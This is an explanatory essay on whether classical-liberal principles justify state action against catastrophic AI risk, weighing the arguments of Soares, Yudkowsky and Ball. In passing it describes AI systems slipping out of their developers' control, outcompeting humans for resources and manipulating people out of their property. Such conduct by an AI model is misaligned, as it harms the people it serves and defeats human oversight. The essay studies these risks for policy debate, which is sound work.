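# Whether catastrophic AI risk justifies state intervention on classical-liberal grounds

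## What classical liberals think the state is for, and what counts as catastrophic AI risk

Classical liberalism is a political tradition that presumes in favour of individual liberty and free markets and gives the state a limited role, usually defence, courts and some public goods. Classical liberals think every use of state force needs a justification, and they accept few justifications. Almost all of them rank protecting people from violence, theft and fraud first.

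Some AI researchers and company heads warn that the most capable AI systems could kill or ruin very large numbers of people. If they are right, restraining the companies that build these systems might be ordinary protection from violence, or it might be the kind of economic regulation that classical liberals have opposed for two centuries. The answer depends partly on which version of classical liberalism one holds and partly on what the danger is supposed to be.

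### From no state to a limited one

The labels "classical liberal" and "libertarian" overlap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*, many people who called themselves liberals came to favour a larger economic role for the state after the Second World War, and their opponents adopted the two names to distinguish themselves. "Libertarian" now tends to suggest natural rights and strict limits on the state. Friedrich Hayek, who argued from economics and law, is usually given the milder label, "classical liberal". Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, says in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* that "classical liberal" signals libertarian impulses plus some thought about what the state does for business, infrastructure and national defence.

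Anarcho-capitalists want no state at all. The economist Murray Rothbard, in the Mises Institute's *For a New Liberty*, argued for abolishing all of government, including its police and courts. In his scheme, as Bet On It summarises it, police firms sell subscriptions and hire private courts to settle their disputes, and law develops as the courts compete for customers. Anarcho-capitalists object morally that a state claims a monopoly of force and funds it with taxes, when no private person may do either. Libertarians who reason this way hold that officials have exactly the same rights and duties as everyone else.

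An anarchist who holds that view can still accept the use of force against danger. If anyone may use force to stop an attack, a policeman may too, so the question of whether the state may shut down a dangerous AI laboratory becomes whether anyone may. The anarchist still objects to forcing other people to pay for the protection. National defence is the hardest case for this position, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* points out, because private firms would struggle to sell it. A missile shield over a city protects households whether or not they pay for it, and so would a defence against a runaway AI system.

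Defenders of the minimal state think the state should provide only police, courts and an army. On the strict version of this view, even a tax-funded road violates someone's rights. The best-known defender is the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* appeared in 1974. His state protects life, liberty, property and contract. It may not redistribute income, make people moral or protect them from themselves, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*.

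"Minimal" here limits the reasons for which the state may act, not directly its size. A country under invasion, for example, may need an enormous army just to protect rights. So believers in the minimal state cannot reject AI regulation merely because it would be large or expensive. They have to show that it protects nobody's rights or that it violates rights in the process.

Classical liberals in the narrower sense go further and let the state supply some things that markets supply badly. Adam Smith gave the sovereign three duties: defence against other societies, the administration of justice, and certain public works and institutions. In a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Adam Smith* (2022), he describes the public works as projects whose profit could never repay the individuals who built them, even though society might gain far more than they cost.

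Smith also accepted some restraints on private conduct. He wanted to stop banks from issuing notes in small denominations, and he admitted that such a rule infringed natural liberty, by which he meant each person's freedom to pursue his own interest within the laws of justice. Klein and Matson (2022), in *What's Natural About Adam Smith's Natural Liberty?*, describe the rule as an exception to Smith's own principle. He defended it by arguing that every government, however free, ought to restrain uses of liberty by a few "which might endanger the security of the whole society". Adam Smith's Lost Legacy (2013) reproduces the fuller passage, in which he compares the rule to the duty to build party walls, which keep fire from spreading between adjoining houses.

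Smith's party wall example matters for AI because the law forces the owner to build the wall before there is any fire, though the owner may never have harmed anyone. Smith calls this a violation of natural liberty and endorses it anyway. But party walls are cheap, and eighteenth-century cities burned often enough that the danger was well known. Someone who invokes Smith to justify state intervention in AI needs a separate argument that its danger is comparably well established.

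In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) gave the modern version of the argument for state action. He described "neighborhood effects", which are the effects of one person's actions on others when it is not feasible to charge or compensate those others. His example is a man who pollutes a stream and so forces the people downstream to exchange good water for bad. They might have agreed to the exchange at a price, but individually they can neither avoid it nor make him pay.

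Friedman accepted some state intervention, writing that "The consistent liberal is not an anarchist", but he wanted it limited. He thought neighbourhood effects could justify a state-run city park, because the houses around it all benefit and a toll collector at every gate would cost too much. They could not justify a state-run Yellowstone, because it has few entrances and visitors can pay at the gate. He complained that people had used neighbourhood effects "to rationalize almost every conceivable intervention", and he added that government action creates neighbourhood effects of its own, the most important being the threat to freedom.

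### Arguing from rights and arguing from consequences

Classical liberals across this range also disagree about why liberty should be protected, and for AI that disagreement may matter more. Some start from rights that people hold whatever the results, while others defend liberty because free societies turn out better.

Nozick argued from rights, which he treated as side-constraints, or limits on what anyone may do to a person, however much good would come of it. His reason was that people are separate, so "there is no moral outweighing of one of our lives by others". Someone who endures an operation to live longer gets the benefit himself, but when officials impose a loss on one person to benefit others, that person gets nothing back.

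This limits both developers and officials. An AI developer cannot justify endangering strangers by pointing to the diseases that AI will cure, since the strangers never agreed to that trade. Nor can officials restrain a developer who is violating nobody's rights just because doing so would make the world safer. The case for intervention therefore depends on whether building the system wrongs someone or threatens to.

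The consequence-based tradition descends from Hume, Smith and Mill and includes Hayek and Friedman. Friedman drew up a balance sheet for each proposed intervention and always listed the threat to freedom among the disadvantages. The weight he gave that threat depended on circumstances, including how large the government already was. Someone who reasons this way wants to estimate how likely the catastrophe is, how bad it would be, how much of it the policy would avert and what disadvantages the policy would have. They can accept a ban on conduct that has not yet wronged anybody, and can tolerate a real danger if removing it would do more harm than good.

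Catastrophic risk poses a problem for both groups. The philosopher Richard Arneson objected that if people's rights over themselves are absolute, nobody may violate them even slightly for the sake of a great benefit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adapting a line of Hume's, remarks that such rights would seem to forbid scratching one person's finger to save the whole world. Seizing a blameless company's chips to prevent extinction might be a similarly small violation that absolute rights would forbid. For consequence-based liberals, the problem is that if even a tiny chance of extinction carries almost unlimited weight, it can justify nearly any state power despite the presumption of liberty.

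### What the danger is supposed to be

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Today's frontier systems will soon be ordinary, so a law that names them will end up covering the wrong ones. Three dangers count as catastrophic, and they raise different problems for a classical liberal.

*Misuse* means that people use an AI system to do enormous damage. Hyperdimensional gives the example of cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants, and Ball expects help with biological weapons to follow. The oldest liberal answer is to punish the attacker and leave the toolmaker alone. That answer is less adequate as the damage grows, because punishment does little for thousands of dead and may not deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

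*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts in ways its developers and users did not intend and cannot stop. This can happen without any hostility in the system. There may be no human attacker, and if anyone has done wrong, it is whoever built or released the system. The argument for holding the developer responsible is therefore more direct than with misuse, but the evidence that the danger is real is more contested.

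*Extinction* is an outcome that either misuse or loss of control might cause. Writers on the subject usually class it as an "existential risk", together with the permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. It stands apart for a liberal because it would leave nobody to compensate, no court to order compensation, and no chance to correct mistakes through the trial and error on which free societies rely.

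People define "catastrophic risk" differently. Ball uses the phrase only for misuse, which he thinks justifies some regulation, but he doubts existential risk and opposes pauses and bans on AI development. The broader definition also includes loss of control, with extinction as the extreme case. People who agree that the state should act against "catastrophic AI risk" may therefore disagree about almost everything it should do.

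### A dam above a valley

A simple example illustrates the economic and legal terms. A man owns a dam, and his total assets, including the dam, are worth $10 million. The valley below the dam is worth $1 billion. Each year the dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting and destroying the valley. Repairs costing $200,000 a year would remove the risk.

The expected loss is one thousandth of $1 billion, or $1 million a year, so the repairs are worth five times what they cost. But the owner skips them because he can lose at most the $10 million he has if the dam bursts. His own expected loss is $10,000 a year, so for him the repairs cost twenty times what they save.

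The danger to the valley is a *negative externality*, a cost that someone's activity puts on others without their agreement and that he does not pay himself. (Friedman's neighbourhood effects include these costs, as well as benefits that nobody can charge for.) Libertarian economists often propose property rights as the remedy for externalities. If a common pasture is divided into private fields, for example, each herder bears the cost of his own overgrazing. This remedy fails in the valley because, although every field may have an undisputed owner, the man who may flood the fields cannot pay for them.

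*Tort liability* is a court-enforced duty to pay for harm wrongfully or dangerously caused to others. Under a negligence rule, the owner pays if he was careless, and skipping $200,000 of repairs that would avert $1 million of expected loss looks careless. Under *strict liability*, he pays even if he was careful. The choice of rule makes no difference here, because the valley's residents can collect at most $10 million under either one. The owner is *judgment-proof*, meaning that he can't pay for all the harm he may cause and so isn't deterred by the full amount.

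A person can be judgment-proof without being poor. Let p be the yearly chance of disaster, H the harm and W the owner's wealth, with W smaller than H. A precaution that removes the risk is worth taking if it costs less than p × H, but an owner who cares only about his own money will take it only if it costs less than p × W. He will skip any precaution whose cost falls between the two. In this case, he would need to be worth at least $200 million for the threat of a lawsuit to make him do the repairs.

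Hyperdimensional applies the same reasoning to AI. Suppose that an attacker uses a model from Anthropic, a leading developer, to do $5 trillion of damage, and that the company is worth $800 billion. Anthropic could pay only 16 cents for each dollar of damage. By the dam owner's arithmetic, it would skip any precaution that costs more than 16 per cent of the expected harm it averts. This overstates the neglect, because companies also care about their reputations and their staff would rather not cause a disaster, but the gap in the financial incentive remains.

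A *Pigouvian tax*, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm an activity does to others, so that the person acting takes that harm into account. When the harm is only a risk, the tax equals the expected harm. If the state charges the owner $1 million for each year the dam stays unrepaired, he will spend the $200,000 to fix it. The tax works where the lawsuit failed because it comes due before the flood, while he can still pay. But a tax collector has to know the odds of a flood in advance, whereas a court only has to see that the dam burst and count the damage. For frontier AI, there is no agreed figure for the odds of a catastrophe.

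The residents could also pay for the repairs themselves. Each of the 5,000 households would pay $40, which is less than its expected loss of $200. But safety from the flood is a *public good*, something that everyone can enjoy at once and from which no one can be excluded. A household that refuses to pay is as safe as its neighbours once the dam is repaired, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay, and the money may never be raised. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods for this reason.

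All of this is reasoning from consequences. Someone who argues from rights asks whether exposing the residents below the dam to a danger they never agreed to already wrongs them, or whether only a flood would. Nozick held that people have some rights against risk as well as against completed harm. If the danger itself wrongs the residents, the owner may have to make the dam safe even if repairs cost $5 million a year, five times the expected loss. Someone who weighs only costs and benefits would not require repairs at that price. If only a flood would wrong the residents, they may have no claim against the owner until one happens.

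The dispute over AI comes down to three questions. First, is the danger a wrong that developers do to other people, or a market failure to be weighed against the drawbacks of correcting it? Second, may anyone use force to prevent the harm before it occurs? Most libertarians would let a victim stop an attacker who is about to strike, but a company training a new AI model does not obviously pose such an immediate threat. Third, would the state do better than the courts, insurers and the companies themselves? Officials have interests of their own and might, as Ball fears, try to keep the most powerful systems for the government.

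## Libertarians who accept extinction risk and want AI development halted

Some of the people who most want governments to halt AI development are libertarians. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls himself an old-school libertarian, raised on Robert Heinlein's science fiction. RobertM, a software engineer who helps run the discussion site LessWrong, is another. They still distrust the state, but they think superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) would probably kill everyone if companies built it with anything like today's methods, and they expect companies to try.

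RobertM has the impression that libertarians who ask for AI regulation are more pessimistic about AI than others who ask for it. This could be a selection effect, since people who dislike nearly all regulation would have to be more frightened than others before asking for it. So the pattern doesn't show that libertarians in general fear AI more than other people.

### Pay the people you endanger, or stop

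Nate Soares, MIRI's president, makes the moral argument in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (posted as So8res, 2023). He begins with a factory whose lead dust threatens the health of a neighbour's child. The neighbour could hire armed men to shut the factory, but the owner could hire armed men to keep it open. Many libertarians would make the owner pay for the damage instead. If the bill is high enough, he will switch to another metal or find a way to contain the dust.

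This works only if the owner can pay. Like the man with the dam, a company could do far more damage than it is worth, and limited liability means its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Soares calls limited liability a subsidy for risk, because shareholders keep the gains from a gamble while strangers bear most of the losses.

Insurance can remove the subsidy. Suppose a hundred equally wealthy people each have a 1 per cent chance of doing damage worth ten times what they own. On average one of them will do it, so if each puts a tenth of his wealth into a common fund, the fund can cover the expected damage. Soares calls it "theft with extra steps" to take a large risk with other people's lives or property without the money or insurance to cover it, and he wants society to treat it as theft.

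Soares argues that AI developers are risking everyone's life. Ordinary insurance would not restrain them, because insurers would sell cover against extinction for almost nothing, since nobody would be left to make a claim. He therefore wants developers to pay everyone they endanger upfront to be allowed to take the risk. On the same principle, airlines might owe a tiny sum to people who live under flight paths, while AI developers would owe an enormous one because he thinks the danger is large and falls on everybody. He leaves open how to calculate the sum, but says developers should stop until they can pay it.

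Soares describes the payment as a trade, which requires both parties to be willing. Readers replying to him pointed out that some people would not accept any sum for a substantial chance of death. If everyone has to agree, any one of eight billion people can veto the project, and the rule becomes a ban on endangering the whole world. But if a court or an official may set the price, developers can buy the right to endanger people who refused. A libertarian who follows Nozick would find that hard to accept, because the money compensates people for a choice someone else made for them.

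Soares would rather do all this without a state, through an agreement not to steal and to cover one's liabilities, enforced by refusing to trade with anyone who breaks it. He doubts that the world can organise this. He spent years on technical safety research partly because he expected little from governments, but the research made little progress. He now asks for an alliance of states to shut down AI development everywhere until researchers understand what they are building. He calls this a last resort and does not predict that it will succeed. The private arrangement does not exist, but states have at least cooperated to control nuclear weapons.

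The shutdown Soares supports is therefore stricter than his principle, which would let a developer continue if it paid. The difference matters little if the danger is as great as he believes, because no company could afford the price. If the danger is much smaller, his argument favours charging developers instead of stopping them.

### When slowing progress is the purpose

Soares argues mainly from what developers owe other people. RobertM addresses libertarians who judge regulation by its results. They usually oppose it because it makes research and business more expensive, which slows technology and economic growth. But someone who expects a particular technology to kill everyone, perhaps within a decade or a few decades, has no reason to want it sooner, so he would count the delay as a benefit of regulation.

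A libertarian can hold this position without thinking well of officials. RobertM expects regulation to cause delay, as it often does, and he wants the delay so that researchers can work out how to make superintelligence safe. He doesn't expect government-ordered safety tests to reliably catch a dangerous superintelligence, or legislators to settle what an AI should value. The objection that governments are clumsy doesn't answer his argument, because he is relying on that clumsiness to slow development.

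Delay can still be a bad choice, as an example that RobertM includes from another writer shows. In the example, superintelligence arrives in ten years without intervention, with a 90 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a good future. Intervention postpones its arrival to twenty years from now and cuts the chance of extinction to 80 per cent. In the other 20 per cent of cases someone controls the AI, but three times out of four the result is an authoritarian dystopia. That leaves a 5 per cent chance of a good future, half the chance without intervention. Whether a libertarian should accept the delay depends on how much better he thinks a dystopia is than extinction.

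One reader of the post doubted that extra time alone would help much. He argued that if governments had halted chip production for a year in 2003, safety researchers would have learned almost nothing, because the systems they needed to study did not exist. He also thought a temporary ban on large training runs might backfire, because companies would keep improving their methods, prepare to spend heavily when the ban ended, and then advance suddenly. These objections apply more to a short pause than to the open-ended halt that Soares and Yudkowsky want, though even an open-ended halt might collapse early.

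A free-market economist who shares the fear of extinction argues that competition will not correct the problem. When a bakery's noise bothers its neighbours, they can bargain with the owner. When its smoke covers a city, there are too many victims to bargain, but the city government can act. If the smoke harms the whole world, governments have to agree with one another, which they do badly. If the harm arrives decades after the profits, politicians have little reason to care. With AI, people also disagree about whether there is any harm at all.

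Competition also weakens individual conscience. An AI researcher knows that his employer would replace him if he quit, so he can tell himself that his work adds little to the danger. A company that slows down expects a rival to overtake it. The economist concludes that the race could continue even if everyone in it recognised the danger and would give up a good deal of wealth to reduce it.

His tentative remedy is to let AI companies collude, though he admits this might make them dangerously powerful. Adam Smith complained that people in the same trade seldom meet without conspiring to raise prices, and AI developers might similarly agree to slow development. This should interest classical liberals because the state would have to lift a restriction, not impose one. But the cartel would have to hold together without a law to bind its members.

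### A worldwide ban

Yudkowsky wants a law that binds everyone. In a 2023 *TIME* article, he proposed a worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He restated the case in April 2026 in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Under his proposal, governments would gather the specialised chips that companies use to train and run large AI systems into a limited number of data centres, and permit their use only under international supervision.

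Yudkowsky acknowledges that a ban on building superintelligence would rely on force. As a child he learned from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that every tax ultimately rests on a threat to shoot people who resist. He still believes this, but he now distinguishes force that people can foresee and avoid from force that they can't. People who pay their taxes know that nobody will shoot them for tax resistance. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would likewise know that he could avoid the force behind the ban by not building superintelligence.

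Yudkowsky concedes that predictable laws can still be unjust, such as one that makes a peasant hand over two-thirds of his harvest. So he also justifies this particular law by who would be hurt without it. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would normally leave the matter to them and the company. If it endangers bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, different cities and countries can try different laws, and people can choose where to live. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, he thinks governments have to settle the matter by treaty. He argues that superintelligence would do that, so a ban in only one country would protect nobody, including its own residents.

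The same reasoning leads Yudkowsky to reject private violence. If developers are threatening everyone's life, a libertarian might ask why the victims must wait for a government before defending themselves. Writing after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, Yudkowsky answers that such attacks cannot prevent extinction. If one company is ruined, its rivals will buy the chips, and if one researcher dies, another will make the discovery a few months later. Preventing extinction would require a rule that applies everywhere, which only states can enforce.

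One reader agreed that predictable force is preferable but objected that states do not always use force predictably. Some governments make exceptions to their own rules whenever it suits them. In the English Civil War, Parliament claimed to be defending settled law against a king who was breaking it. The objection applies to the treaty, which relies on its signatories to follow its rules and to use their new powers only to enforce them.

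Soares and Yudkowsky address the fear of excessive state power in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that the bar for state intervention should not be low, but they think superintelligence clears it easily. Their treaty would forbid governments to build superintelligence too, so officials could not take over the project they had closed. They also say ordinary people would barely notice a ban if it came soon, because building the most advanced AI still takes a huge number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Yudkowsky compares the ban to the control of nuclear weapons, which did not require the world dictatorship that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought it would.

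That comparison is more persuasive for chips than for ideas. In *Why a research ban?*, Soares and Yudkowsky say that governments must also outlaw the publication of better AI algorithms, because efficient enough methods would let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers. They guess that the law would deter about 99.9 per cent of individuals. Police and intelligence agencies would pursue the rest, including underground networks of researchers, as seriously as they would someone enriching uranium in a garage. This is probably the hardest part of the plan for a classical liberal to accept, because it would make publishing mathematics a crime and require officials to monitor what researchers tell one another.

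A ban also requires a willingness to use military force against countries that refuse to join. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that a government that understood the danger would want to sign, since building superintelligence would kill its own people too. If a government tried to build it anyway, Soares and Yudkowsky would accept limited military action, and even war, as self-defence. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

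MIRI has turned these ideas into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes limits on the computation used to train an AI system, tracking of AI chips and legal bans on dangerous research. MIRI's *Summary* lists sanctions as a means of enforcement, followed by narrow cyber and military operations if other methods fail. Scher and colleagues think the plan would be enough if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

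### Predicted harm and invented externalities

A reader sympathetic to libertarianism thought Soares had missed the reason for having strict rules. The reader argued that libertarians want the law to forbid only a short list of clearly defined harms because government power tends to grow, whereas Soares would penalise developers for harm that is merely predicted. A legislator would have to decide how much harm to predict, and could use that discretion against many activities that a free society ought to allow.

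Soares had said in the post that he was defending a principle, not setting out a full scheme. The objection still applies, because officials cannot enforce a principle until someone turns it into a rule. A ban on training above a fixed amount of computation would meet the objection better than a price on risk, since a company can measure its own computation and know whether it is complying. The ban on dangerous research again requires discretion, because someone has to decide which research is dangerous.

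Another reader defended acting on predictions by analogy with self-defence. If your neighbour Bob stacks dynamite on his own land, right beside your house, and says he just likes the look of it, you need not wait for him to light the fuse before stopping him. Now suppose Bob is building a nuclear reactor at home. He means no harm, but he trusts his own skill far more than you do. The reader thought you could stop him too, if a reasonable person would be confident that the project was likely to do you serious harm.

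This answers the claim that libertarians may never act on a prediction, although some would apply the principle only to the dynamite. Rothbard, for example, allowed force only against a direct and immediate threat. The principle also makes the case against AI developers depend on what reasonable people believe, and the same reader acknowledged that reasonable people agree much less about AI than about reactors.

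Other critics feared that anyone could restrict anyone else by inventing an externality. A preacher, for example, could forbid homosexuality by claiming that God will punish the whole city for it. A defender of Soares replied that these cases differ from ordinary pollution. He contrasted a man who admits that his litter harms wildlife but refuses to clean it up with the preacher's neighbours, who deny that their conduct causes any harm. When people disagree about whether something causes harm, the defender said, they need courts whose rulings both sides respect.

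That reply helps against the preacher but does little for Soares, because many AI developers and their supporters also deny that their conduct will cause the harm. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Soares and Yudkowsky's book for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Chilson (2026) calls their thesis an extraordinary claim and says they lack the extraordinary evidence it needs. A court would have to decide whether he is right before it could treat developers as thieves.

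### Losing to AI without anyone breaking the rules

Another objection is that AI may ruin humanity and libertarian principles could not prevent it. AI systems could slowly become better than people at every job, then outbid them for land, energy and materials until people have nothing left. Nobody would have attacked, robbed or cheated anyone. By strict libertarian standards, the losers would simply have lost a competition, and if they banded together to make the winners pay, they would be the ones using force.

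One answer, suggested by a reader, is to settle ownership before the competition starts. Each living person might receive a random share of everything in the universe that nobody yet owns, which they could sell or keep. People whose labour had become worthless could then live off their property, for instance by renting land to the AI systems. The reader admitted that the shares would be arbitrary, but thought that good enforcement of property rights could make the scheme work.

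The critic who had raised the objection expected people to lose their property anyway. AI systems far better than humans at selling could talk them out of it through many voluntary deals, much as loan sharks profit from people who are bad with money. Owning shares in the AI companies would not help, since an AI could write a very persuasive offer to buy them back. The defender of property rights replied that the law could treat overwhelming persuasion as a kind of theft, as it presumably would if some people learned to control minds. He granted that such persuasion would be hard to distinguish from ordinary advertising, and claimed only that such a society was possible in principle.

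Soares's argument does not apply to this case, because the developers have not exposed anyone to a risk of being killed or robbed. A libertarian who judges by consequences can still object that the outcome is terrible, but one who argues only from rights would have to show that the AI systems used force or fraud somewhere in the long series of sales.

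## Classical liberals who accept a narrow state role against catastrophic misuse

Dean Ball rejects the halt that Soares and Yudkowsky want, but he too thinks the state should act against one kind of AI danger. Ball advised the Trump administration on AI and helped write its AI Action Plan, which Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* calls laissez-faire. In 2026 he and Ben Buchanan, his counterpart in the Biden administration, published an article in the *New York Times* that called for "appropriate guardrails", especially against catastrophic risk. Some of his former allies accused him of changing sides, and he defended himself in the Hyperdimensional essay *Before Leviathan Wakes*. (Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.)

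Ball still opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", with catastrophic misuse as his one exception. He rejects laws against algorithmic discrimination, pricing and addiction, rules against misinformation, and taxes meant to protect jobs from AI. He expects existing law and private experimentation to deal with most problems, although he would also repeal much of that law.

### Ball's four reasons

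Ball begins with the obvious point that large-scale death and destruction are very bad. This is a reason to want someone to prevent them, but it doesn't show that the state should.

He then says that national defence is a main reason to have a state. Every classical liberal except anarchists would agree. But defence usually targets the attacker, so a government could do its duty by hunting down hackers and protecting the computers of hospitals and power plants, without giving AI developers any orders.

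Ball's economic argument concerns developers. He thinks they have little incentive to prevent catastrophic attacks if prevention costs them money now, because even Anthropic, at $800 billion, could not pay for the $5 trillion attack he imagines. Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that companies profit directly from new features but only indirectly from security.

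Anthropic's conduct is some evidence against this. In 2026 it declined to make a model called Mythos generally available because it thought the model's hacking abilities were too dangerous. But its restraint doesn't bind the next company that builds such a model. *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball has been a fellow, cites the episode as a reason to give up laissez-faire.

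For large developers at least, the economic argument also applies only to enormous disasters. The computer scientist Stephen Casper and his co-authors define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. They took these thresholds from frontier AI laws, as he explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). A company worth $800 billion could pay for $1 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit could deter it if courts would hold it responsible for a customer's attack. A start-up worth $50 million could pay for only 5% of that damage. Ball's argument therefore supports regulating small developers at a much lower level of harm than large ones.

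Ball's last reason, which he thinks may be the most important, is that the state will get involved anyway. Once AI models can serve as weapons, national-security agencies will want to control them, and Ball sees the recent dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War as a sign of this. He fears that the agencies will keep the best systems for themselves, which would give the government a new instrument of tyranny and deprive everyone else of the benefits. Many libertarians share this fear but respond by denying that the risks exist. Ball thinks denial would delay state involvement only briefly at best, and that opponents of state power should define a narrow role for the state before officials settle on a broader one.

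He sums up his aim in a phrase from the economist Tyler Cowen, "sustainable methods of perpetual interference". The phrase comes from *A simple model of AI governance* (2026), a very short Marginal Revolution post in which Cowen says he trusts private companies with powerful AI more than he trusts any administration. But Cowen expects that if the federal government feels it has no control, "it will lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wants interference that improves safety somewhat and gives officials some control, "and the feeling of control, but not too much control". These aims can conflict, since a thick monthly report might make officials feel in control without making anyone safer.

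### Private inspectors

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to join. The private bodies would check that those that did met a heightened standard of care, and the law would then protect them from tort suits over what customers do with their models.

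The safeguards Ball has in mind include making models harder to trick into ignoring their restrictions, monitoring for illicit requests, and letting the government test models for national-security risks before release. Several private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and inspection methods. They would certify companies rather than individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly and a legal definition of a "frontier model" soon covers small firms using older technology.

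In Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*, Ball argues for private bodies over a regulator. Nobody yet knows how to measure an AI system's safety properly, he reasons, so the first rules will probably be wrong and need frequent changes. But government rules ought to be stable and predictable, because a government can imprison people and seize their property. A private body can safely experiment because it has no such powers. Ball admits that his scheme would trust the AI field with a great deal of power over itself, and he wants transparency rules and government oversight to keep it accountable.

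In the same essay, Ball compares much of AI policy to arguing about environmental permits aboard the first spacecraft to Mars, before the colonists have worked out how to get food and water. A reader replied that permits would become urgent if one of the colonists planned to pour toxic chemicals into the water supply. Ball later accepted much of this point, in effect, by making an exception for catastrophic misuse, which separates rules that might prevent mass death from the rules he thinks can wait.

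Ball's scheme fits awkwardly with his economic argument. He says developers take too little care because they can't pay for the worst harm. Yet he would exempt certified developers from liability for misuse by customers, which would remove the financial incentive they still have. Liability would give Anthropic a reason to take at least the cheaper precautions against a $5 trillion attack. Once certified, it would have no such reason unless its private inspector insisted on them. Ball distrusts juries on technical questions and may think this a good trade, because an inspector can act before anyone is hurt. But safety would then depend on how strict the inspectors are, and developers would choose their own. Ball recognises the danger of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it.

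The developers most in need of inspection may be the least likely to volunteer for it. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that a very large attack would probably involve either a poorly protected commercial model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. Ball acknowledges that people who download a model can often remove its safeguards cheaply, and that its developer usually can't see what they do with it. In 2025, Ball thought the benefits of open models probably outweighed their added risks, but that this could change, and he left it to a future system of governance to decide what to do if it did.

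### The charge of betrayal and the Industrial Revolution

The loudest attacks on Ball came from effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. According to Compact, many of them called him a turncoat on X and said he had joined the enemies of innovation. Ball says he has also been accused of secretly being a Democrat or an effective altruist (a member of a movement that has long warned about AI risk), and of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He replies that his views can be explained without a hidden motive. He wants to reduce the danger of misuse and stop the national-security agencies from taking over AI, and he thinks both problems are unavoidable.

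That is a fair answer about his motives, but rules can favour large companies whatever their author intended. A reader responding to the Hyperdimensional essay argued that developers such as Anthropic would gain from any regime that suppressed cheaper open models. The reader also thought that controlling AI amounts to controlling information, since a model only makes existing dangerous knowledge a little easier to use. Ball's proposal would not ban open models, but it could put them at a disadvantage if large customers insisted on a certificate that the models' developers could not get.

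Compact criticises classical liberals for almost the opposite reason. Classical liberals usually argue that leaving companies alone makes everyone richer and that intervention leads towards tyranny. But some AI industry leaders predict that their technology will create a "permanent underclass", and Compact says many people in the industry believe they are building an instrument of world government. It traces this belief to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used "singleton" to mean a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. If one developer's AI became powerful enough to dominate the world, laissez-faire would have produced the central authority that classical liberals fear.

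Compact thought it saw a hint of this in Ball's own essay. Ball had written that AI might one day perform enough of the state's core functions to allow "new architectures of civilization", an idea that intrigued him as a classical liberal and frightened him as a conservative. Compact asked why any classical liberal would be attracted to a top-down project to remake the world.

Ball replied that he doesn't expect a singleton. He thinks the best precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which changed the world in ways nobody could have predicted. He thinks it ended well, but conceded that "much of it was done to people rather than by them" and that a reasonable person at the time might have opposed it. Compact called this well put and said it had not meant the article mainly as a criticism of him.

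The Industrial Revolution shows that a society can change completely without anyone directing the change. Thousands of manufacturers competed, and none of them came to rule the world. The comparison is reassuring about AI only if developers also keep competing, which Compact doubts. It is also little help in judging what people should have done at the time, since they could not know how industrialisation would turn out. Ball asks whether a classical liberal of that period should have welcomed the new world, and leaves the question open.

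### Misuse without loss of control

People who fear extinction ask why Ball would have the state guard against misuse but not against loss of control. Most of his reasons apply to both. Mass death is just as bad if no human attacker caused it, and the damage could also exceed the developer's wealth. For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* argues by analogy with nuclear weapons that national defence is relevant too. A government that wants reliable command of its missiles should want reliable command of very powerful AI systems, and researchers do not yet have a convincing way to provide it.

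So Ball's distinction depends on how likely he thinks each danger is. He explained his doubts about existential risk in a reply to Congressman Beyer, beneath the Hyperdimensional essay. He says researchers have made more progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, than many of them expected a decade ago. He also thinks that no single AI will know everything, because companies have strong reasons to guard their data. For example, the owner of a chip factory who uses AI agents will demand that their developer keep his data from rival factories. People can therefore limit what each agent knows. Ball also thinks intelligence is extremely useful for solving practical problems, but not infinitely so.

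He makes an exception for biology, where he finds it plausible that an AI could design a weapon capable of wiping out humanity. He already supports strong biosecurity to guard against misuse, and the same protections would help in this case.

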